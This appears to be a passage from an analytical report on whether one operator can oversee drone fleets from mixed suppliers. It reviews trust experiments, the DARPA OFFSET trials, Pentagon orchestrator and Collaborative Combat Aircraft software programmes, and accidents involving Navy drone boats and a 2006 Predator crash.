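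Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had four assistants with different names and voices. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lights responded correctly only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after this change.

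| Average trust, before → after | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room, whereas with one voice it fell for the living room and rose for the other rooms. This pattern had a partial eta squared of 0.17, meaning that it accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings left after excluding what other effects explained. The researchers interpret the shift in every room as a sign of system-wide trust. That interpretation is debatable because trust in the good aids rose, the opposite of the result in the gauge experiments, and moved closer to the level appropriate for perfect aids. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students with one voice may have been learning how reliable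 each room's aid was.

The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. A separate voice for each manufacturer's drone might help operators keep their opinions of the drones separate, but there is little reason yet to expect it to improve their interventions. If a common controller gives every drone the same display and voice, operators may find it harder to remember which one has been unreliable.

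### Experienced pilots

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports the clearest contrary result, from an experiment by Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones, one of which was unreliable in four of the scenarios. The pilots' trust in the other three drones did not fall significantly, but they reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone.

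In Mator and Piper's experiment, reported in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager told them about it by headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target.

Some scenarios used a single type of drone, called either "Snake" or "Lion", and others used two of each. Mixing the types had no significant effect on trust. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a mixed fleet, but the types differed only in their names and suggested capabilities, and two manufacturers' products would differ far more. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference.

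A null result from 13 people is weak evidence that no effect exists. In a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings under two conditions, a sample that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Repeating the scenarios helps somewhat, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The fault was also mild, since a drone that briefly falls behind gives a pilot less cause for alarm than one that misidentifies three targets in ten.

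Experience may still explain why only a few studies have found component-specific trust. According to Lopez and colleagues, most studies of trust in several aids use undergraduates who have had little time with the system. Only three of the studies they discuss took place over several days, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust. In two of them, by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could lose trust in one part of it without losing trust in the others. A drone crew with months of practice on each model may also be able to lose trust in one model without losing trust in the rest, though a soldier who has just received an unfamiliar model is probably closer to the undergraduates.

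Time pressure and danger could still weaken that advantage. Lopez and colleagues note that experiments finding system-wide trust often imposed deadlines or demanding tasks, which left participants little freedom in how they used the automation. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 participants defended an area alongside an automated partner that had its own zone to protect. Each participant started with $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 for a poor score. Those with more to lose intervened more often in the partner's zone but did not score significantly higher. Losing $40 is much less serious than coming under fire, but the result suggests that soldiers may take over from their machines more often than laboratory volunteers do, without much benefit.

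Operators who command a swarm as one unit may also trust all of it less when parts of it fail. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of it degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how well it acquired targets. An operator might therefore call back a swarm that was still doing its job.

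### Aids with the same accuracy and different settings

Operators can need to treat two equally accurate aids differently. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study involving Canada's defence research agency, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people from a university community to find mines in sonar images. Target-recognition software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers ran it at two settings, and it was right in 83 of 100 images at each. The figures in the last two rows are calculated from the researchers' counts.

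| In 100 images, 50 with a mine | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that a silence is right | 80% | 88% |

An operator should be more willing to comply with the software at the first setting and more willing to rely on its silence at the second. All participants worked with both settings, but the researchers told only one of the two groups which setting was in use. The uninformed group became more inclined to report a mine when the software gave more false alarms, while the informed group hardly changed (partial eta squared = 0.08 for this difference). The informed group also trusted the software more (partial eta squared = 0.06).

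These effects were modest, and the information did not make participants significantly better at telling mines from other objects. The software was of doubtful value, since participants averaged 84% correct in their second round without it, and 81% and 82% with it.

The study matters for mixed fleets because two companies could choose different settings and both truthfully advertise their software as 83% accurate. An operator who switched from one product to the other without knowing this would be in much the same position as the uninformed participants. A line on a briefing card could tell the operator which setting each product uses. The results suggest this would make the operator's responses more consistent, but would not necessarily help the operator find more mines.

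### Old habits on a new control station

Negative transfer occurs when a habit learned on one device causes errors on another. The risk should be greatest when the devices look alike but require different actions, because the familiar appearance prompts the habitual response. For example, an operator might flip a switch that brings one drone home but cuts another's motors. A control station that looks completely different would probably slow the operator down but lead to fewer quick, confident mistakes.

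Mode confusion can happen on a single product if the operator doesn't notice that the mode has changed. In a mixed fleet, it can also happen when the operator reads the mode correctly but expects it to do what a similar mode does on another product, as in the mix-up between ArduPilot's Altitude Hold and PX4's Hold.

The trust experiments can't be used to estimate how often either problem occurs, because the researchers changed how the aids behaved but not what the controls meant. A direct test would first train operators on one station until stopping a drone was routine. Each operator would then move to one of three stations: an identical one, one with a new layout but the same commands, or one with the old layout but different meanings for some commands. During an ordinary mission, a drone would head for a forbidden area without warning.

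The delay on the station with the new layout would measure the time lost searching for a control. Wrong first commands on the station with changed meanings would measure negative transfer. Asking operators what the drone was about to do would reveal mode confusion. Results like these could replace the invented times in the earlier time budget.

Researchers could measure delays with a fairly small group, but measuring wrong commands would require many more trials. If the changed meanings raised the share of wrong first commands from 2% to 6%, an experiment would need about 370 independent emergencies per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Ten emergencies per operator would not be independent, because operators start to expect another emergency after the first few. An experiment with 30 people could therefore miss a tripling of the error rate.

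### What operators know about their vehicles

Asking operators whether they understand the situation is a poor way to find mode confusion, because a confused operator may sincerely say yes. Researchers on situation awareness have a better method. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter pauses the task, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. A common alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), uses people's own ratings:

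score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured both participants' factual awareness and their ratings of their own awareness. The 31 participants used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target. Messages warned them of hazards that the robots could not detect, and they responded by marking the dangerous squares on a map or swiping to push nearby robots away. Participants with better factual awareness tended to rate their own awareness higher and perform better. Perception and projection were the parts of awareness most closely connected with performance.

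Projection is also likely to suffer most from mixed equipment. An operator can see that a drone is in "Return" mode and know why, but still be wrong about whether it will climb to 15 metres or 60. The robots in the study were all of one kind, so participants had only one set of behaviours to learn. Self-ratings may be less accurate when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning, which is a good reason to use factual questions when testing a mixed fleet.

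*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of tasks and kept more than half the robots active in nearly 94%. It is hard to know how much the interface contributed, because the robots could search for the target by themselves and all participants used the same tablet design.

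Better situation awareness does not always lead to better results. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' situation awareness, but their missions still went less well than they could have, partly because the pilots had not fully adapted their tactics. A better display would not have fixed this procedural mismatch.

### When the number of drones changes

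Operators gain and lose drones during a mission through handovers, crashes and empty batteries. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how these changes affect workload. In the experiment, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

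In one experiment, 16 people watched between four and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from clip to clip. Compared with when the number had not changed, workload was generally the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. In a second experiment, 18 people watched up to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The workload pattern persisted to some extent for changes of four but disappeared for larger ones. Accuracy showed no clear pattern for small changes, but it fell after an increase of eight and rose after a decrease of eight.

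If the effect is real, taking one drone away from an overloaded operator may not bring immediate relief. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change may prompt a mental reset, and that designers could use this deliberately. That seems premature, because they compare averages without reporting significance tests, the samples are small, and some participants described large changes as stressful or disorienting. Designers would need much better evidence before deliberately startling someone who is supervising armed drones.

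Participants also watched the clips for only a few seconds and sent no commands, so the clips left out most of an operator's job. In field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, operators controlled real vehicles while researchers measured their workload. Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most of the monitoring in practice, leaving operators to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems. To do either, an operator would have to remember how each manufacturer's controls work.

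## Field trials in which one operator controls a mixed fleet

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA tested whether one person could command a large group of small drones and ground robots in the mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. Two teams built separate systems for the programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). At the final exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, researchers measured commanders' workload during missions with real vehicles, in bad weather and with unreliable radio links.

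### Vehicles and tactics in the OFFSET exercises

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN. Its fleet had a ground robot and four models of drone, from four manufacturers, at prices from about $750 to $3,900. The team could also add simulated vehicles, which appeared on the same display and took the same orders.

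The commander worked in a room without a view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander chose pre-programmed tactics from a menu instead of steering each vehicle. These tactics included surveying a building, forming a cordon, and exploring a building's interior.

To survey a building, the commander could point at it and select "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher then searched for nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. The tactic needed drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof, and the dispatcher chose them by camera position, regardless of model. Each drone planned its own route, and another could replace it when its battery ran low. The team also combined many tactics into a plan before a mission, and the commander then released each phase with a signal.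 A menu at the cursor offered simple commands for single vehicles, including "Stop" and "return to launch".

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Two commanders took turns. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these readings into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers added a value for visual workload and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100, with a new estimate every five seconds. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

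The commanders crossed that threshold in eight of the 12 shifts with data, but only about 3% of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while a shift could last more than three hours.

| Period | Estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
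| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift with high winds and network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

Overload was most common when the commander was trying to launch many vehicles at once, free vehicles that had blocked each other, or issue orders through a failing system. The longest period of overload came during the network failures of 17 November. A commander is most likely to need to stop something at such moments, so the timing of overload matters more for oversight than the average.

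The 3% figure is also uncertain. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The score therefore could not rise when the display became crowded. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress probably pushed some scores too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the method partly counts as physical work.

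The result also depends heavily on the overload threshold, which came from earlier work on supervising a single aircraft. If the scores in each shift followed a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, a threshold of 55 instead of 60 would put about 12% of the estimates in the overload range.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 mixed robots. On 16 November, the team added 30 virtual vehicles to its 91 real ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated. Both commanders had helped develop the system and practised with it for three to eight hours a week. Only the commander gave orders to the vehicles, but a sizeable crew changed batteries, watched for hazards, ran the dispatcher and told the commander which tactics to launch.

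The researchers did not test how quickly a commander could notice a fault and stop a vehicle, but bad weather led to an unplanned example on 17 November, when gusts reached 28 miles per hour. The commander launched a mission at 13:31, and the display did not show the vehicles' positions. Almost immediately, 3DR Solo drones began to fall. The commander could not issue tactics until the position data returned, and began ordering the Solos home at 13:37, six minutes after launch. Colleagues had already noticed the problem and were asking for the recall, so most of the delay came from the system that carried the command.

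The average workload score for that shift was 50, within the normal range, so a trial that recorded only the average would have missed the most important failure of oversight that day.

### What integration took

In OFFSET, the manufacturers supplied the vehicles and the Raytheon-led team supplied the control system. Every model carried a companion computer and a modem for the team's mobile network, and the team's software translated the commander's tactics into instructions for all of them. The exercises therefore tested mixed hardware under one control system, but not whether one person could oversee products that each came with its maker's own control software, as the drones in the earlier village example did.

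The second team, led by Northrop Grumman, took a similar approach. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that they customised, configured and maintained more than 250 small vehicles and tested them at five military ranges over four years. They replaced the standard networking in ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, with their own. They also built a radio network that let vehicles message each other directly, and a set of gestures that worked on laptops, touchscreens and headsets. In the final exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

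A measure called fan-out helps to explain why commanding by tactic was necessary. It estimates how many identical robots one person can operate:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. Dividing the sum of the two by the interaction time estimates how many robots one person can operate. With hypothetical times of 290 seconds and 10 seconds, the estimate is 30 robots. If unfamiliar commands raised the interaction time to 20 seconds, it would fall to about 15. A tactic that sends a dozen vehicles in one interaction raises the number again. The formula assumes that the robots take turns needing attention, so it is of little use for predicting how many one person could handle in an emergency when several need it at once.

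The two teams had the same sponsor and scenarios, and both divided a mission into tactics, simpler actions called primitives, and the algorithms that carried these out. But when DARPA put both fleets in the same town for the last few shifts, their systems shared very little information. The Raytheon-led team's display showed the other team's vehicles but not their tasks or capabilities, and it showed their batteries as either full or empty.

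DARPA avoided most of the difficulty by giving each team half the town. One commander recalled largely ignoring the other team. The second commander found the division straightforward but noticed that the extra position data slowed the display. Adams and colleagues reasonably expect that workload would have been higher if the fleets had mixed, which is the situation armed forces face when they buy from several suppliers.

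### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon is now trying to buy an orchestrator, software that turns one operator's instruction into tasks for many different uncrewed systems. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to DIU (2026), the awards could total $100 million.

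Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints. They could enter only before the first sprint, and any company that fails to complete one drops out. The best performers can go straight to follow-on contracts. Commanders are supposed to give orders by voice, text or touch, specifying the effect they want, its timing and its limits. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the launch, said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

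Evaluators in live tests considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate a range of uncrewed systems, according to Executive Gov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The department announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department had not yet published results and planned to do so when the challenge ended.

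Those results will be most useful if they cover the operator's understanding as well as workload, because an orchestrator can reduce workload by showing the operator less information. The baseline also matters, since almost any shared display should require less work than separate control stations. Evaluators could test Donovan's requirement directly by pausing missions to ask the operator factual questions, as in the situation-awareness test SAGAT.

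Commands in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Suppose an operator says "pull back from the road" while one drone is watching the road and another is relaying radio traffic beside it. The software has to determine which drone the operator means and how far it should move. Confirming the command takes seconds, but without confirmation the operator may not discover a misunderstanding until the wrong drone moves. A stop control that bypasses the language software would be a sensible precaution.

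In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for its own orchestrator but did not say whether the contract came from the challenge. The company says its product needs no changes to the manufacturers' hardware or software. That would avoid the years of preparation the OFFSET teams needed, but the orchestrator could presumably use only the functions each manufacturer has made available. NODA AI also says missions continue when communications degrade. Commanders may want that, but operators would need to know beforehand how long a drone will continue its mission after losing contact.

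### Drone wingmen with interchangeable software

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force owns the plan for how their parts connect, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), so that parts from different companies can be swapped. A-GRA separates the mission software, which decides how to carry out an order, from the aircraft.

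In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had used A-GRA to put Collins Aerospace's software on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44. The announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, presents this as proof that the service does not depend on a single vendor. General Atomics said its aircraft accurately followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026).

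Later that month, the YFQ-44A switched software in flight. It took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which completed the same tests before the aircraft landed. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) adds that the companies had spent several months running many simulations and hardware tests together. Anduril's head of engineering called the integration a significant technical undertaking, even with the architecture in place. McDonald's *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (2026) reports that in April, Northrop Grumman switched between three companies' mission software during a three-hour flight of its own test aircraft.

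Another February test was closer to what a fighter pilot would face. An F-22 pilot ordered a General Atomics MQ-20 drone to manoeuvre, patrol and respond to threats (AviationPros, 2026, *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22*). Autonodyne supplied the pilot's interface and the government supplied the mission software. If the drone had responded incorrectly to an order, the fault could have been in any of the three products or in the connections between them. By October, an F-22 had also directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, Hivemind flew several of the new aircraft in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

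The Navy has started with the tools its planners already use. In September 2026, personnel assembled a mission plan, shared it with an MQ-20, and watched the aircraft carry it out. The programme's manager said that connecting the planning tools to the aircraft could reduce the burden on operators (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). A familiar planning tool should make it easier for operators to see what the aircraft is supposed to do, but they still need a way to see when and why it departs from the plan.

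### What a pilot needs to know after a software change

The software behind a pilot's screen may change often. In June 2026 the Air Force put six companies into a six-year supplier pool and chose three of them to start competing immediately. It plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027 but can buy licences from any of the six throughout the period, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). All six must comply with A-GRA, according to Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*.

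As with STANAG 4586, two compliant programs can carry out the same order differently. For example, a pilot might be used to a wingman that turns away as soon as it receives "break off". A new program might finish its current turn first, to keep its radar on a target, and break off eight seconds later. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft would fly another two kilometres in that time. Both programs could pass a test that required the aircraft to break off, and the pilot's screen could look the same with either one.

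The pilot should know which program and version is in control, and which familiar commands now have a different effect. They should also know when the aircraft may reject a command or act without one, and what it will do if the link breaks. Knocton and colleagues' mine-detection results suggest that the pilot should also know whether the new supplier has set its alarms differently.

When an aircraft switches programs in flight, the pilot also needs to know whether earlier orders still apply. If the pilot has told the first program to stay south of a river, the second has to receive that limit, and the pilot has to be able to confirm that it did. Otherwise the screen could show a boundary that the aircraft no longer follows.

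A briefing may not be enough to prevent negative transfer from the old program. Pilots could practise with the new program in a simulator, including an unexpected need to stop the aircraft, but frequent retraining would offset some of the speed the Air Force hopes to gain from swapping software. An option that would need less retraining is to require every supplier's software to respond in the same way to a lost link and to a few critical commands, such as breaking off and returning home, and let companies compete on everything else. The Air Force has some leverage because it will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback, and it could make predictable behaviour one of those needs.

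### An allied trial under electronic attack

Allied forces operating together bring equipment from different countries as well as different companies. In late 2023, a trial called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE) used a network of British- and American-made ground robots, some standing in for autonomous launchers. It aimed to evaluate whether autonomous systems could operate and support missions under electronic attack, according to Executive Gov (2024).

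TORVICE therefore tests the machines more than the people overseeing them. Electronic attack is still a good way to test oversight, because differences in link-loss behaviour show up when links fail. During one OFFSET shift, the position data fell at least half a minute behind. The commander kept assigning tasks and later said, "We were flying blind." In a trial with deliberate jamming, organisers could compare what operators believed about each vehicle with the vehicle's own records.

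### Whether a common interface hides differences

The strongest argument for a common interface is that the operator doesn't have to search for the right control station. No one could have commanded the 174 OFFSET vehicles if each had its own station. In the earlier time budget, a shared screen recovered more than half the time lost.

One advantage of separate stations is that an operator who picks up a company's tablet knows whose drone they are about to command. On the Raytheon-led team's display, all drones had the same generic shape. Pointing at one brought up a symbol with its payload, battery level, connection and current task. Adams and colleagues do not list the model among these details. The model seldom mattered, because the dispatcher assigned vehicles by their equipment, but it did on 17 November, when the commander had to recall the Solos.

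A more serious case involved real and virtual drones, which the dispatcher treated alike when assigning vehicles to an order. During one shift, the commander had to launch only virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. Each drone's symbol showed whether it was virtual, but the commander had to pick through the drones individually. One of the two commanders described selecting single vehicles as tedious and error-prone, and felt at the limit when forced to do it because the automatic assignment could not be trusted.

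Defenders of common interfaces can reply that these are faults of particular displays, and that a good interface would show the differences. For example, the display could have given the Solos their own colour and warned the commander about the wind before launch. The OFFSET commanders also adapted quickly in some respects. One said it took little time to learn which vehicle types the other team's symbols represented.

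The reply is right about what a display can do, but the display needs accurate information from each manufacturer. The common standards let manufacturers decide much of how their vehicles stop and what they do when they lose the link, so the interface may have nothing to show. Missing information can also look like real information, as when the other team's batteries appeared full or empty and a label reading "unknown" would have been safer.

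Operators also have limited attention. The Raytheon-led team had to let commanders hide whole classes of objects because the display could not usefully show everything at once. Showing every difference between models would crowd it further. It would be better to show a difference only when it affects the command the operator is about to give. If the operator selects several drones and is about to order them to stop, the screen could mark which will hover, which will circle and which have not reported recently.

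Even then, operators might see the difference and fail to act on it, as participants may have done in Kluck and colleagues' experiment. A field trial could settle much of this by giving ordinary operators who had not helped build the system the same mixed fleet and the same unexpected fault. One group would use separate stations, a second would use a plain common display, and a third would use a common display that marked differences when the operator gave a command. The organisers would record how long each operator took to stop the right vehicle and whether the operator had correctly predicted where it would stop.

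## Accidents and test failures in which systems or stations did not agree

In the summer of 2025, two US Navy tests of drone boats off California ended in accidents. In the first, one company had built the boat and another had written the software that steered it. In the second, boats from two rival builders collided. These are probably the closest public examples of accidents in a mixed fleet, but the Navy has said little about either. Investigators described two older cases in much more detail, a 2006 drone crash and the shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003, but neither involved control stations from different manufacturers.

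### The boat under tow

The boats in the June test were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot vessels built by BlackSea Technologies. They belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. Two other companies, L3Harris and Anduril, had each written software that let a GARC steer itself, and the Navy was mainly testing that software. This account comes from Manson's book on military AI, *Project Maven* (2026), as excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

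On 23 June, support boats were towing the GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor Marina. The GARCs' engines were in neutral, and the autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. At about 3:28 p.m., a GARC with L3Harris's software accelerated while still tied to its towboat. It swerved from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The GARC then turned back towards the capsized boat. A second captain drove a boat between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water about three minutes after the GARC first accelerated. He had no serious injuries.

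DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the GARC had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. In August, Reuters cited one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both this accident and the July collision on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such breakdowns would be a mismatch between suppliers' products, but the source did not say which message had failed or in which accident.

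Manson later reported that a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the GARC at least 80 metres from every other object. The towboat was presumably much closer, so the software was probably trying to move the GARC away. If so, the software followed its rule correctly, but its developers had not written the rule for a boat under tow.

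Disabling the lock would have allowed the mode to change but not caused it, and Manson does not explain what switched the mode on. It is also unclear why the GARC turned back towards the capsized boat, when the 80-metre rule should have sent it the other way. The software failures that Reuters' source mentioned might explain the mode change or the turn, but there is no public evidence that they do.

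L3Harris told Manson that the operator was not its employee, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of equipment from different manufacturers. Both statements may be true, but neither explains why one mistaken message could remove the protection. The fixes included a physical button on the boats to block accidental commands and a prominent display of each boat's mode, which people near a GARC had probably found hard to tell. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons, which matters when several of them supply the same test.

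### The July collision

A few weeks later, during another Navy test, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by sight as Saronic's Corsair and the other as a GARC. The GARC hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on course afterwards.

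The Navy and both builders declined to comment on the incidents. The press accounts do not make clear whose software was steering either boat, or whether the GARC had any means of detecting the Corsair. Two boats of the same make could also collide like this if the moving one had poor obstacle detection. The mix of builders would matter if, for example, the Corsair had reported its position in a form that the GARC's software could not read, but nobody has reported that this happened.

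After the collision, the Pentagon's DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. DIU gave no reason for the pause, so the pause does not establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision. DIU may have been reacting to the June accident or to something else.

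| Step of oversight | June: boat under tow | July: collision |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The captain noticed; unknown when the dock operator did | Staff noticed the stalled boat; unknown whether they noticed the one approaching |
| Understand | Probably failed, because the boat did not display its mode prominently | Unknown |
| Choose and send a command | Failed for the captain, who had no way to take control; unknown for the dock operator | Unknown |
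| Command takes effect | Unknown whether anyone sent a stop command | Unknown whether anyone sent a stop command |

In the June entries, the captain was in the best position to see what the GARC was doing but had no way to stop it, so a better display on the dock would not have solved the problem. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the captain lacked causal power, while the operator who had it was ashore and had just used it by mistake.

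In July, the staff may have stopped watching one boat because they were busy with another, one of the delays that Cummings and Mitchell modelled. A GARC can travel at 22 knots, or about 11 metres per second, so staff who looked away for half a minute could miss 340 metres of its approach. This is only a plausible explanation, since nobody has published a record of what the staff were watching.

### Boats that stop in the wrong place

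Stopping a drone boat does not always make it safe, because a stalled boat is still an obstacle. In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked overnight to tow them to shore and finished at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen.

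The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a follow-up report, warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. Anduril replied that it had fixed the software fault that caused the problem and that testing had then resumed. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company also said large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such problems. Anduril was defending itself, but its account fairly describes how two sound products can fail together. The excerpts do not identify the boats' builder or the input the software rejected, so they are not enough to confirm that this is what happened.

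In a civilian accident in August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots hit a small uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. The research boat was in a "hold mode" that kept it in position. Its pilot was working from home, with the boat's navigation cameras turned off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operators had not adequately monitored the boat while it was holding position, and that other boaters could hardly see it, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. Only one uncrewed system was involved, so the accident is not evidence about mixed fleets. But the investigators published what mode the boat was in, whether its cameras were on and how well it was monitored, which accounts of the July collision leave out.

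### Two consoles near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The accident shows, almost second by second, how a disagreement between two control consoles can cause a pilot to lose an aircraft. It cannot show the effect of mixing suppliers, because General Atomics had built the drone and employed its pilot, and the two consoles were nearly identical parts of one system.

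On the pilot's console, one lever controlled the drone's fuel supply. The forward position kept the engine running and the middle position shut it down. A Border Patrol agent was using a second console to operate the camera, and on that console the corresponding lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. When the first console froze, the checklist required the pilot to match the lever positions before transferring control to the second, but the pilot did not. The second console's lever was still in the middle, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

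NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) puts the transfer at 3:32:57 a.m. An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later, and the station lost all data from the drone at 3:35:03. In those two minutes, the pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The warning was on a crowded lower display, and the upper display was not showing engine data. Every fault triggered the same tone, and a technician in the room who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

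The pilot thought the second console had frozen too. The technician switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone fly its programmed link-loss route, which was supposed to start with a climb. Without engine power, the drone could only descend. It sank below the radio's line of sight, and it had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power, so nobody could regain control.

The recorded data showed that the second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A US Coast Guard crew had done so in July 2004, when the engine of a very similar drone stopped after a switch between operating positions.

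The pilot at Nogales had about six times as long as the operator in the earlier 20-second example, but he misunderstood the fault, and the response to it removed his remaining means of control. These problems mattered more than any delay in noticing the fault, and a faster radio link would not have helped. In the NRC's formula, this failure would mostly raise Pc, the chance of a mistake even when there is enough time.

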